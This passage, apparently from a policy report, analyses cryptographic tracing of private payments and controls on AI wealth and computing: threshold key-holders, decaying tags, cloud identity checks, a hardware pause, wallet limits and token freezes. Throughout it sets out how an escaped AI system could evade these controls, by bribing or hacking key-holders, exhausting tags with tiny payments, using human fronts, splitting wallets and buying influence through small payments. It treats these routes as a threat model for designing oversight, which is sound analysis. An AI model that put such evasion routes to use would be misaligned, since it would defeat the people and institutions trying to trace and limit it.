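If exchanges demanded viewing keys from everybody, refusing would hurt even people with nothing to hide. An opposition campaigner who needed to turn coins into rent money would have to show the exchange whom she had been paying, while an AI system that bought computing power directly with coins might never need the exchange. Neha Narula (2025), who works on digital currencies, argues that regulators should not treat private payment systems as suspicious or force everyone to use gatekeepers who must report on them.

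### Opening records without consent

*Accountable Privacy for Decentralized Anonymous Payments* (Garman, Green and Miers, 2016) describes three ways to give a tracing authority access that users cannot refuse. All three build on Zerocash, the academic design behind Zcash.

The simplest option is identity escrow. Every payment carries an encrypted copy of its details, which only the authority can decrypt, and a zero-knowledge proof that the copy is accurate. The network rejects any payment without this proof. The authority can open anyone's payments, and must decrypt everybody's to find those of one person. Users have to trust it not to abuse this power.

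Coin tracing follows marked money, such as a ransom. Each coin contains its own encryption key. When someone spends a marked coin, the system encrypts the keys of the resulting coins under the old coin's key, then encrypts the result again under the authority's key. An authority that can open one marked coin can therefore open every later coin that comes from it. Any payment that includes marked money produces only marked coins, so the authority could eventually trace every coin in the network. Garman and colleagues expect exchanges to clear the marks from coins that pass through them.

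With accountable user tracing, the authority regularly gives each user a new encryption key, for example every day. A suspect receives a disguised version of the authority's own key, and everyone else receives a disguised key that opens nothing. Users can't tell which kind they have. If the authority later publishes the random numbers it used for the disguises, each user can check whether it was tracing them.

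Police often have court orders that forbid such an announcement, so Garman and colleagues also suggest search tokens. The authority must spend a token to issue a key that works, and at the end of the period it reveals how many tokens are left. The public learns what fraction of users the authority searched, but not which ones.

The dummy keys stop a future government from reading what people bought before it came to power. They would also hinder an investigation of an AI system. If the authority began tracing the system in June, it could not read the system's payments from May, when the system might have paid for its computers. Identity escrow would preserve that payment history, but it would also preserve everyone else's.

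### Splitting the key

All three methods rely on one authority, but the idea of dividing the power is older. *Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* (2019) describes an early electronic cash system in which several publicly appointed trustees could identify a coin's owner, and another system that gave consumer rights organisations a role.

Modern designs usually split the key mathematically. Just as two points determine a straight line, five points can determine a more complex curve. A designer can hide the key, a secret number, in such a curve and give one point on it to each of nine organisations. Any five of them can then open a record, but four together learn nothing about the key. In *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026), each regulator does part of the decryption with its own share, so nobody ever assembles the whole key.

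*PEReDi* (2022) applies this approach to a central bank currency. Each user has a hidden tracing key, and each of their payments carries a tag computed from that key. If enough committee members cooperate, they can reconstruct the key and find all of that user's payments. The design's guarantees hold as long as only a limited minority of the participants are corrupt.

Other proposals also record what the committee does. *VeilAudit* (2025) requires each request to name a case and the payments involved, and it records which regulators approved the request and when. In *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi*, regulators check that the record they opened belongs to the payment they asked about, and they log each decryption on the blockchain. Outsiders could then see if regulators opened an unusual number of records, such as 10,000 in a week.

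Burleson and colleagues suggest a simpler division, in which the police hold one key and a neutral gatekeeper who insists on a warrant holds the other. They concede that no known organisation is set up to do this, and that every country might demand a key. Users could choose their own country's key when withdrawing money, but a government could still bring a legal case in bad faith to force the key-holders to cooperate.

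*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system for tracing AI agents that is working under internal testing. A legal authority compels one agency to hand over a reference for the agent, then compels the national identity service to turn the reference into a name. The paper argues that making agents permanently untraceable to the people behind them would provide "immunity" instead of accountability. It also states that the Chinese system is not a threshold scheme like the five-of-nine arrangement. The same authority can compel both agencies, so dividing the records between them protects users from a rogue employee much better than from the state.

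| Design | Who starts the disclosure | What the reader learns | Can the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash viewing key (Electric Coin Company) | The owner, perhaps because an exchange asked | The payments of one address | Yes, but the exchange may refuse the coins |
| Proof to a bank (Buterin and colleagues) | The owner, because the bank asked | Which deposit a withdrawal came from | Yes, but the bank may refuse the coins |
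| Gatekeeper (Burleson and colleagues) | Police with a warrant | Which deposit a withdrawal came from | No |
| Identity escrow (Garman and colleagues) | The authority | Any payment, including old ones | No |
| Accountable user tracing (Garman and colleagues) | The authority, in advance | One user's payments while the trace lasts | No |
| *PEReDi* | Enough committee members | All of one user's payments | No |

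### The case against privileged access

Critics call this kind of access a backdoor. Staff may sell the records they can see, hackers may steal them, and a later government may use them against people an earlier one meant to protect. Buterin and colleagues reject two ways of adding privileged access to a system like theirs. One would let police or screening companies see the links between a user's payments while hiding them from everyone else. The other would restrict entry to the whole pool, either by requiring an extra proof from depositors or by making them wait while a central risk scorer decided whether to reject them.

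They object that both arrangements give special powers to somebody, and that no candidate is suitable. If private companies had the access, a few of them would own data that no competitor could match. If public bodies had it, countries would quarrel over which ones. Even a perfectly trustworthy institution would change as its staff and government changed, and its special access would attract people who wanted to control it. A successful attack or an employee's mistake could do enormous damage. They accept, however, that people making large payments may give the recipient extra details.

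Some people with access to financial records have misused it. In 2021 a court sentenced a former senior FinCEN official to six months in prison for giving suspicious-activity reports to a journalist. In 2024 a court sentenced Charles Littlejohn, a former contractor for the US tax authority, to five years for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. The people in the files had no say in these leaks, which some readers may think served the public. Companies have similar problems. The technology writer Molly White describes a company that took almost five months to disclose a breach after learning that its support agents were accessing customers' data suspiciously.

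Hackers also target access that governments built for themselves. In 2024, American agencies announced that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

These cases count more against ordinary databases than against split keys. Littlejohn could copy the tax records because he could read them by himself, and a rule requiring four other organisations to agree would probably have stopped him. Banks already hold readable records, so replacing some of those records with encrypted ones that a committee could open would give many people more privacy than they have now. But unlike a bank, which can delete old files, a public blockchain keeps its encrypted copies indefinitely, so thieves who got hold of enough key shares in 2040 might be able to read payments from 2026.

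Supporters of controlled access can also argue that the alternative is often no privacy at all. *Central Bank Digital Currencies* describes the first pilot of Drex, Brazil's digital currency, in which a privacy tool hid payments but couldn't guarantee the disclosure that the central bank considers a legal duty. The review concludes that designs without some channel for supervisors cannot overcome this obstacle. This is a strong reason to build such a channel into official money, but a weaker one for adding a backdoor to Ethereum, where private payments already work without a central bank's approval.

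### Any five of nine

The best reply to the backdoor objection is that an abuser would have to compromise several key-holders. Suppose any five of nine organisations can open a record, and each has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt or hacked, independently of the others. The chance that at least five are compromised is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k organisations out of nine. This comes to about 0.09%, compared with 10% if one such organisation held the whole key.

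Requiring all nine to agree would make abuse rarer still, at one chance in a billion. *Offline Digital Euro* (2024), which describes a digital euro prototype, suggests requiring unanimity because the prototype's trusted party, meant to identify people who spend the same money twice, could otherwise identify anyone from a single payment. But if each of the nine organisations had a 10% chance of being unable to respond, a legitimate request would fail 61% of the time. An AI system trying to stop a trace would also need to bribe or disable only one organisation, rather than the five it would need to stop under the five-of-nine rule.

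The 0.09% depends heavily on the organisations failing independently, which they might not do if they all run the same software or answer to the same government. If there were a 1% chance that one attacker could reach all nine at once, the chance of abuse would rise to about 1.1%, roughly 12 times as high. Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026), in *Track me if you can*, observe that a few bodies, often state-run, tend to hold the shares in practice. Splitting the key gives no protection against a government that controls all of those bodies.

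Public logs don't fully solve this problem. With an ordinary split key, five organisations could open a record without adding anything to the log, by copying the record from the ledger and combining their partial decryptions on their own computers. The search tokens of Garman and colleagues are harder to bypass, because the authority can't issue a working key without using up a token. Even so, an accurate count of searches helps only if someone can punish the authority for making too many.

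### If the attacker is a capable AI

A capable AI system could be much better than human criminals at breaking into the key-holders' computers, and if it had money it could bribe their staff. If it had a 30% chance against each of the nine key-holders, it would have about a 10% chance of getting five keys, so the committee would be no safer than the single organisation with a 0.1 risk. At 50% each it would have a 50% chance, and at 70% each a 90% chance. Once an attacker is likely to succeed against any given key-holder, dividing the key helps the attacker, because it can fail against four of the nine and still get enough keys.

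The key-holders could replace their shares every month, which would force the attacker to steal five shares before the next replacement. They could also each use different software and keep the shares offline. These precautions would help against an AI system but do little against staff it had bribed.

An AI system that gained access to a backdoor built to find AI wealth could see which accounts investigators were tracing and move its own money before they caught up. It could also read everybody else's payments, including those of people trying to stop it. It is hard to say how much this should count against tracing, since an AI system able to defeat five well-guarded institutions could probably break into ordinary banks as well.

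A regime that used AI would have less need to break into private financial records, because it could order the key-holders to open them and then have the AI read every record they opened.

Amores-Sesar and colleagues try to prevent this by limiting how much anyone can trace, as well as who can do it. Their system attaches an encrypted tag to each account. The authority, acting on outside evidence, puts a nonzero number in a suspect's tag and a zero in everyone else's. The tag follows the money and weakens with each payment until it disappears.

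In a toy version, the suspect's number is 2, and each payment multiplies it by 5 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 125. The tag contains 10 after one payment and 50 after two. The third payment makes it 250, which is twice 125, so the tag becomes zero. Even the authority then can't distinguish it from the tag of someone it never suspected. Users can't read their tags, so they don't know whether the authority is tracing them or how many more payments it can trace.

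The researchers' main version, with a limit of ten payments, can distinguish 28 suspects at a time and takes 1.33 seconds to trace them on a laptop. Other versions use larger tags to handle 341 suspects or several thousand. An authority that wanted to trace more people would have to change public settings, which everyone would notice. But it could renew its traces on the same 28 people indefinitely, and a determined regime might change the settings openly.

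A suspect can use up a tag by making small payments before the payment they want to hide. An AI system could routinely send ten tiny payments before every purchase, which a person might find tedious. Amores-Sesar and colleagues suggest counting only payments above a minimum size, or only those to identified recipients. An AI system would then need people willing to pass its money along. If it found enough of them, its money would already have moved by the time the authority put a new tag in its old account.

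## Can AI accumulation be limited without watching payments?

Investigators would trace an AI system's payments mainly because of what the money might buy. A system with a billion dollars in a wallet can't use it to run a copy of itself, hire anyone or change a law until somebody accepts the money. If the sellers of the most dangerous things checked their customers, perhaps everybody's other payments could stay private.

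This is mostly right, although a large holding can matter before anyone spends it. Someone who owns a third of a token's supply can crash its price by selling, so other holders have reason to keep that person happy. But most of the power of wealth comes from spending it, and some purchases are much easier to check than others.

Computing power is probably the easiest to limit, because advanced chips sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity and belong to fairly few companies. Land is also hard to hide, and a court can seize it. Labour is harder to limit because, although many countries make employers check that a new worker has the right to work, a freelancer who takes a job online seldom has to find out who is paying. Influence is harder still, since it can be bought through thousands of small payments for adverts, posts and favours.

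### Identity checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers, often know little about their customers. When the US Commerce Department asked them in 2021 what customer information they collected, they had no common practice but normally required an e-mail address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Foreign firms that resell American cloud services might not track identity at all. The first models tested on *RepliBench* had trouble with identity checks, so checks by cloud providers might also help limit AI accumulation.

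*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes identity checks for the very largest customers. The main aims were to let the US government know who was developing the most powerful models and to close a gap in its export controls on China. A footnote also considers an AI model that, like a computer worm, looks for more computers to copy itself onto. A provider might stop such a model by making sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

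The scheme would use billing records that providers already have. Providers charge by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate how much computation a customer has bought. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold, and a full identity check before the customer crosses it. They would start with a threshold near the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million.

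A company above the threshold would name its directors and beneficial owners, and give the owners' home addresses, dates of birth and government identity numbers. It would also say broadly what it wanted the computers for. If the source of its funding was unclear, it might have to explain it or lose access. The provider would not need to read the company's code or data, or see its other payments.

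A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its order among several providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could look for this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. This method would not help if the customer used a different company name with each provider. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US rule on reporting beneficial owners would make such shell companies riskier, but FinCEN has since exempted domestic companies from it.

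The threshold is also far too high to catch most AI wealth. Egan and Heim were concerned with training new models and set aside the computing needed to run existing ones, which an escaped AI system would need first. If an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour and one copy of the system needs eight chips, then $1 million, only 2% of what it cost to train GPT-4, would run seven copies for a year.

### What ordinary customers would reveal

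In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader check, with no minimum purchase. American cloud providers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including people on free trials. The proposal, which AGORA's database of AI laws lists as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would require a name, street address, email address, telephone number and means of payment. Providers would also log the IP address, date and time each time a customer used or managed the account. They would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

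To establish who was foreign, providers would have to ask Americans for information too, including someone in Ohio renting a small server for a family website. A journalist abroad who ran a banned news site on an American server would have to hand over much more, and the log might show when the journalist was working and roughly where. d/acc's supporters want private tools to protect people like this journalist.

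If a customer paid in cryptocurrency, the provider would record the wallet address. Anyone who obtained the file could then use the public ledger to look up that wallet's other payments, so a check on one purchase would also provide a way to watch payments.

Some companies and groups that commented on the plan doubted it would work, because serious attackers know how to avoid identity checks. AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. A low threshold like this one would catch an AI system's small purchases, but it would also place a considerable burden on ordinary customers. Egan and Heim's high threshold spares nearly all customers but misses those small purchases. One compromise would be to check anyone who rents more than, say, 50 advanced chips at once. Few private individuals do that, but an AI system trying to run many copies of itself might.

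The American rules adopted in 2026 are about China. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed some chip exports there only if the recipient screened its customers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. A broader rule followed in November. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, until then, export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries that could not freely import the chips.

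Under the new rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is roughly the capacity of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022. The rule makes data centres look more closely at who their customers are, but it applies according to where a company is based, regardless of who makes its decisions, so an AI system using a neglected company in Ohio would pass.

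### Buterin's liability rules and hardware pause

Buterin's proposals on AI don't involve watching payments. The first is liability, which would fall mostly on users. He justifies extending it to developers with what he calls a tax on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they must use part of it (20% in his example) for purposes society chooses.

Liability requires very little surveillance because a court looks into a case only after someone has been harmed. For the same reason, it does little about an AI system that is quietly saving money and hasn't yet harmed anyone. It also can't deter a user who has died. It works best before anything goes wrong, by giving a living user a reason to keep a working off switch.

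Vitalik Buterin's idea of making the owners of hacked equipment liable would complement checks by cloud providers, because an AI system that couldn't rent computers might break into some instead.

He goes further only for the case where liability is not enough. The aim would then be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. He mentions existing proposals to register AI hardware and verify its location, then describes a more advanced method:

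1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in every industrial-scale AI machine. The machine stops unless it receives fresh authorisation each week.
2. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each publish a digital signature every week.
3. The machine checks all three signatures and runs for another week.
4. If any of the three bodies withholds its signature, every such machine stops.

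The same signatures work for all the machines, so the three bodies can't exempt a favoured army, punish a particular company or switch off one rogue AI system. Nobody would stop the world's data centres because an AI system had saved $10 million, so the pause is only useful in an emergency. It would be powerful then, because it doesn't require the operator's help or knowledge of which wallets the system uses. The system could rent very little industrial computing, however much it had saved.

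Requiring three signatures makes the pause easy to start, because any one body can start it by refusing to sign. An AI system trying to prevent a pause would have to obtain the signature of every body that refused. But an attacker who wanted to shut down everyone else's AI would need to disable only one of the three bodies.

Buterin leaves consumer devices out of the scheme. He doesn't want "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops", and he thinks the nuisance of connecting every week would discourage governments from extending it to them. The exemption becomes more important over time, because he expects a laptop to do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. This is why he regards the pause as temporary.

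### Could finance have the same threshold?

The same distinction could be drawn for money, although Buterin does not draw it. Holders of very large sums would have to disclose them, just as owners of industrial hardware would have to register it. Everyone else's savings would stay private, as their laptops would.

Stock markets already have rules like this, which apply only to large shareholders. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must generally disclose who they are, where the money came from and what they intend to do. Britain's threshold is 3% for most investors.

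The American rule is better suited to AI wealth than most ownership registers, because it counts anyone who can vote or sell the shares, whoever holds them on paper. It also combines the holdings of people who act as a group. It still relies on a person to file, so an AI system's human front could claim to have made the decisions. But a false filing is an offence, and journalists and other shareholders would question a front who controlled 6% of a large company.

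A British company can also ask anyone it believes to have an interest in its shares to confirm it and to name others with an interest. If it gets no answer, a court can suspend the votes and dividends on those shares and block their sale. The company doesn't have to find the real holder first, so this could work on shares whose owner had died or stopped paying attention.

Even in the stock market, people find ways around disclosure rules. The investment firm Archegos built up enormous positions in a few companies through contracts with banks, with payouts that depended on the companies' share prices. Because Archegos didn't own the shares, it didn't file disclosures of these positions. The public learned how large they were only when the firm collapsed in 2021.

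Such a rule would be much harder to apply to cryptocurrency. Dividing a data centre into 1,000 small ones is expensive and makes some work slower, but dividing $1 billion among 1,000 wallets costs almost nothing. Each wallet would then hold $1 million, a tenth of a $10 million disclosure threshold. Making people add up their wallets honestly would require either an investigation or the kind of cryptographic cap that ties every account to a person. A court also can't suspend bitcoins the way it can suspend voting rights.

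A disclosure threshold therefore seems worthwhile for shares, land and large bank deposits, but fairly weak for coins in self-hosted wallets. Most people would lose no privacy as long as the threshold stayed high, which is not guaranteed. The United States set its $10,000 threshold for reporting cash in the early 1970s and kept it for more than fifty years, while prices rose roughly eightfold. A threshold for large fortunes should rise with prices.

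### Limits on wallets and tokens

The controls could also go into the agent's wallet. Gong lists spending caps, time limits, approved recipients and a way to withdraw the agent's permission in an emergency. He recommends enforcing the firm limits as close to the wallet as possible, so they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. Judgements that need context, such as whether an approved supplier suits a particular job, would be made elsewhere.

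Suppose the candle shop's AI system has a wallet containing $50,000, with a withdrawal limit of $500 a day. If the owner checks it once a month, at most about $15,000 can go missing between checks. But the limit doesn't cover money the system earns. The system could create another wallet with no limit and ask customers to pay into it.

A time limit would be more useful if the owner had stopped supervising the AI system. The owner could give the system a key that expired after 30 days and renew it in person. If the owner died, the system would lose access to the wallet within a month, even if nobody noticed the death or examined a payment. This takes little effort and preserves privacy, so people who set up long-running agents should probably do it by default. It fails if the system can renew the key itself, for example because it has the owner's phone and password.

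Marino and Juels suggest requiring several signatures for a payment, some of them perhaps from other trusted AI agents. If two of three key-holders had to sign, an agent could not spend alone. A human co-signer who knew the owner might ask why she had not been in touch. An AI co-signer would add much less protection if it ran on the same model as the agent and accepted the same excuses.

A circuit breaker stops activity when something unusual happens. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day. A wallet could similarly block all payments if more than 20% of its money left within an hour, until a person restarted it. This protects well against fast theft, but an AI system could move 1% of the balance each day and withdraw half of it in ten weeks without triggering the block.

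Marino and Juels also propose that the companies that issue dollar-backed tokens ask for evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan in a phone app, when a transfer looks abnormal. They worry that agents would trick people into approving transfers without thinking. This might not take much trickery, since a shop owner who had approved 200 orders of wax would probably approve the next request too.

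Marino and Juels acknowledge that somebody often has to install these controls before the agent gets access to money. This is a weakness of all of them, because an AI system that escaped and created its own wallet would have no reason to add any.

The power to freeze dollar-backed tokens belongs to the issuer, not to whoever set up the agent. The token is a smart contract that records how much each address holds. When the issuer adds an address to a blocklist, the contract rejects any transfer from that address, even if the holder has the right key.

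Issuers regularly freeze tokens. AMLBot, a company that screens cryptocurrency payments, counted about $3.3 billion of Tether's tokens frozen at roughly 7,300 addresses between 2023 and 2025. For Circle, the next largest issuer, it counted about $109 million at some 370 addresses. The average was around $450,000 per address for Tether and $300,000 for Circle, so freezes reach sums that would matter to an AI system.

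Even so, Marino and Juels note that dollar-backed tokens remain an effective way to launder money. An AI system that expected a freeze could also exchange its tokens within seconds for ETH, which no company can freeze. Freezing can harm ordinary users too, because an issuer can freeze a dissident's tokens as easily as a thief's, and may do so before the holder can object.

| Control | Does it work without a cooperating operator? |
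|---|---|
| Liability | Not on the AI system, though suppliers and equipment owners may take more care |
| Spending limit | Yes, but only on wallets that already have one |
| Expiring key | Yes, unless the AI system can renew it |
| Several signatures | Yes, while enough human co-signers refuse |
| Circuit breaker | Partly, because the AI system can move money slowly |
| Human approval | Only if a platform insists on it and the person pays attention |
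| Token freeze | Yes, once somebody has identified the address |
| Cloud identity check | Yes, unless a person acts as a front |
| Hardware pause | Yes, but it stops everyone else's industrial AI hardware too |

### Late checks, human fronts and small sums

Critics can reasonably say that checks on purchases come too late. By the time a cloud provider questions a customer, the AI system may have been saving for years and have enough money to try 50 other providers. Payment monitoring might in principle have given an earlier warning, but it is unlikely to identify a law-abiding AI system from its payments, so this advantage may be smaller than it sounds.

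People acting as fronts for an AI system are a more serious problem. Someone with a real passport could open the cloud account, file the shareholding report and approve the unusual transfer. The AI system could also buy computing time from a customer who has already passed the checks, or from a market such as Akash, where people rent out spare computers for cryptocurrency. Mao and colleagues warn that criminals could pass money through chains of agents to hide who ultimately benefits, and an AI system could order computers through a similar chain.

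Large purchases would still be hard to keep secret. Renting 10,000 advanced chips usually means negotiating with a sales team, and a front acting for an AI system would have to explain what the chips were for. The system could avoid that conversation by buying computing in small amounts from many places, but the slow connections between the machines would make training a new model much harder. They would matter less for running separate copies of an existing model.

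Some purchases have no seller to do the checking. Marino and Juels describe a smart contract that offers a reward for a cyberattack and pays automatically once it has confirmation of the attack. An AI system using such a contract would not need to know who might claim the money, and the offer could remain open after people shut the system down.

Most of these controls probably wouldn't stop an AI system from buying influence. With $1 million, it could pay 20,000 people $50 each to post about a proposed law, and no single payment would look important. Election rules have the same gap. American federal campaigns generally have to name donors who give more than $200 in total, so 20,000 donations of $50 could reach a candidate without the donors' names appearing in the campaign's own list. Donating in somebody else's name is illegal, but investigators would have to find out that the money came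 from one source. Lowering the threshold to $50 would make many more ordinary people's political donations public, and the AI system could still avoid disclosure by making smaller donations.
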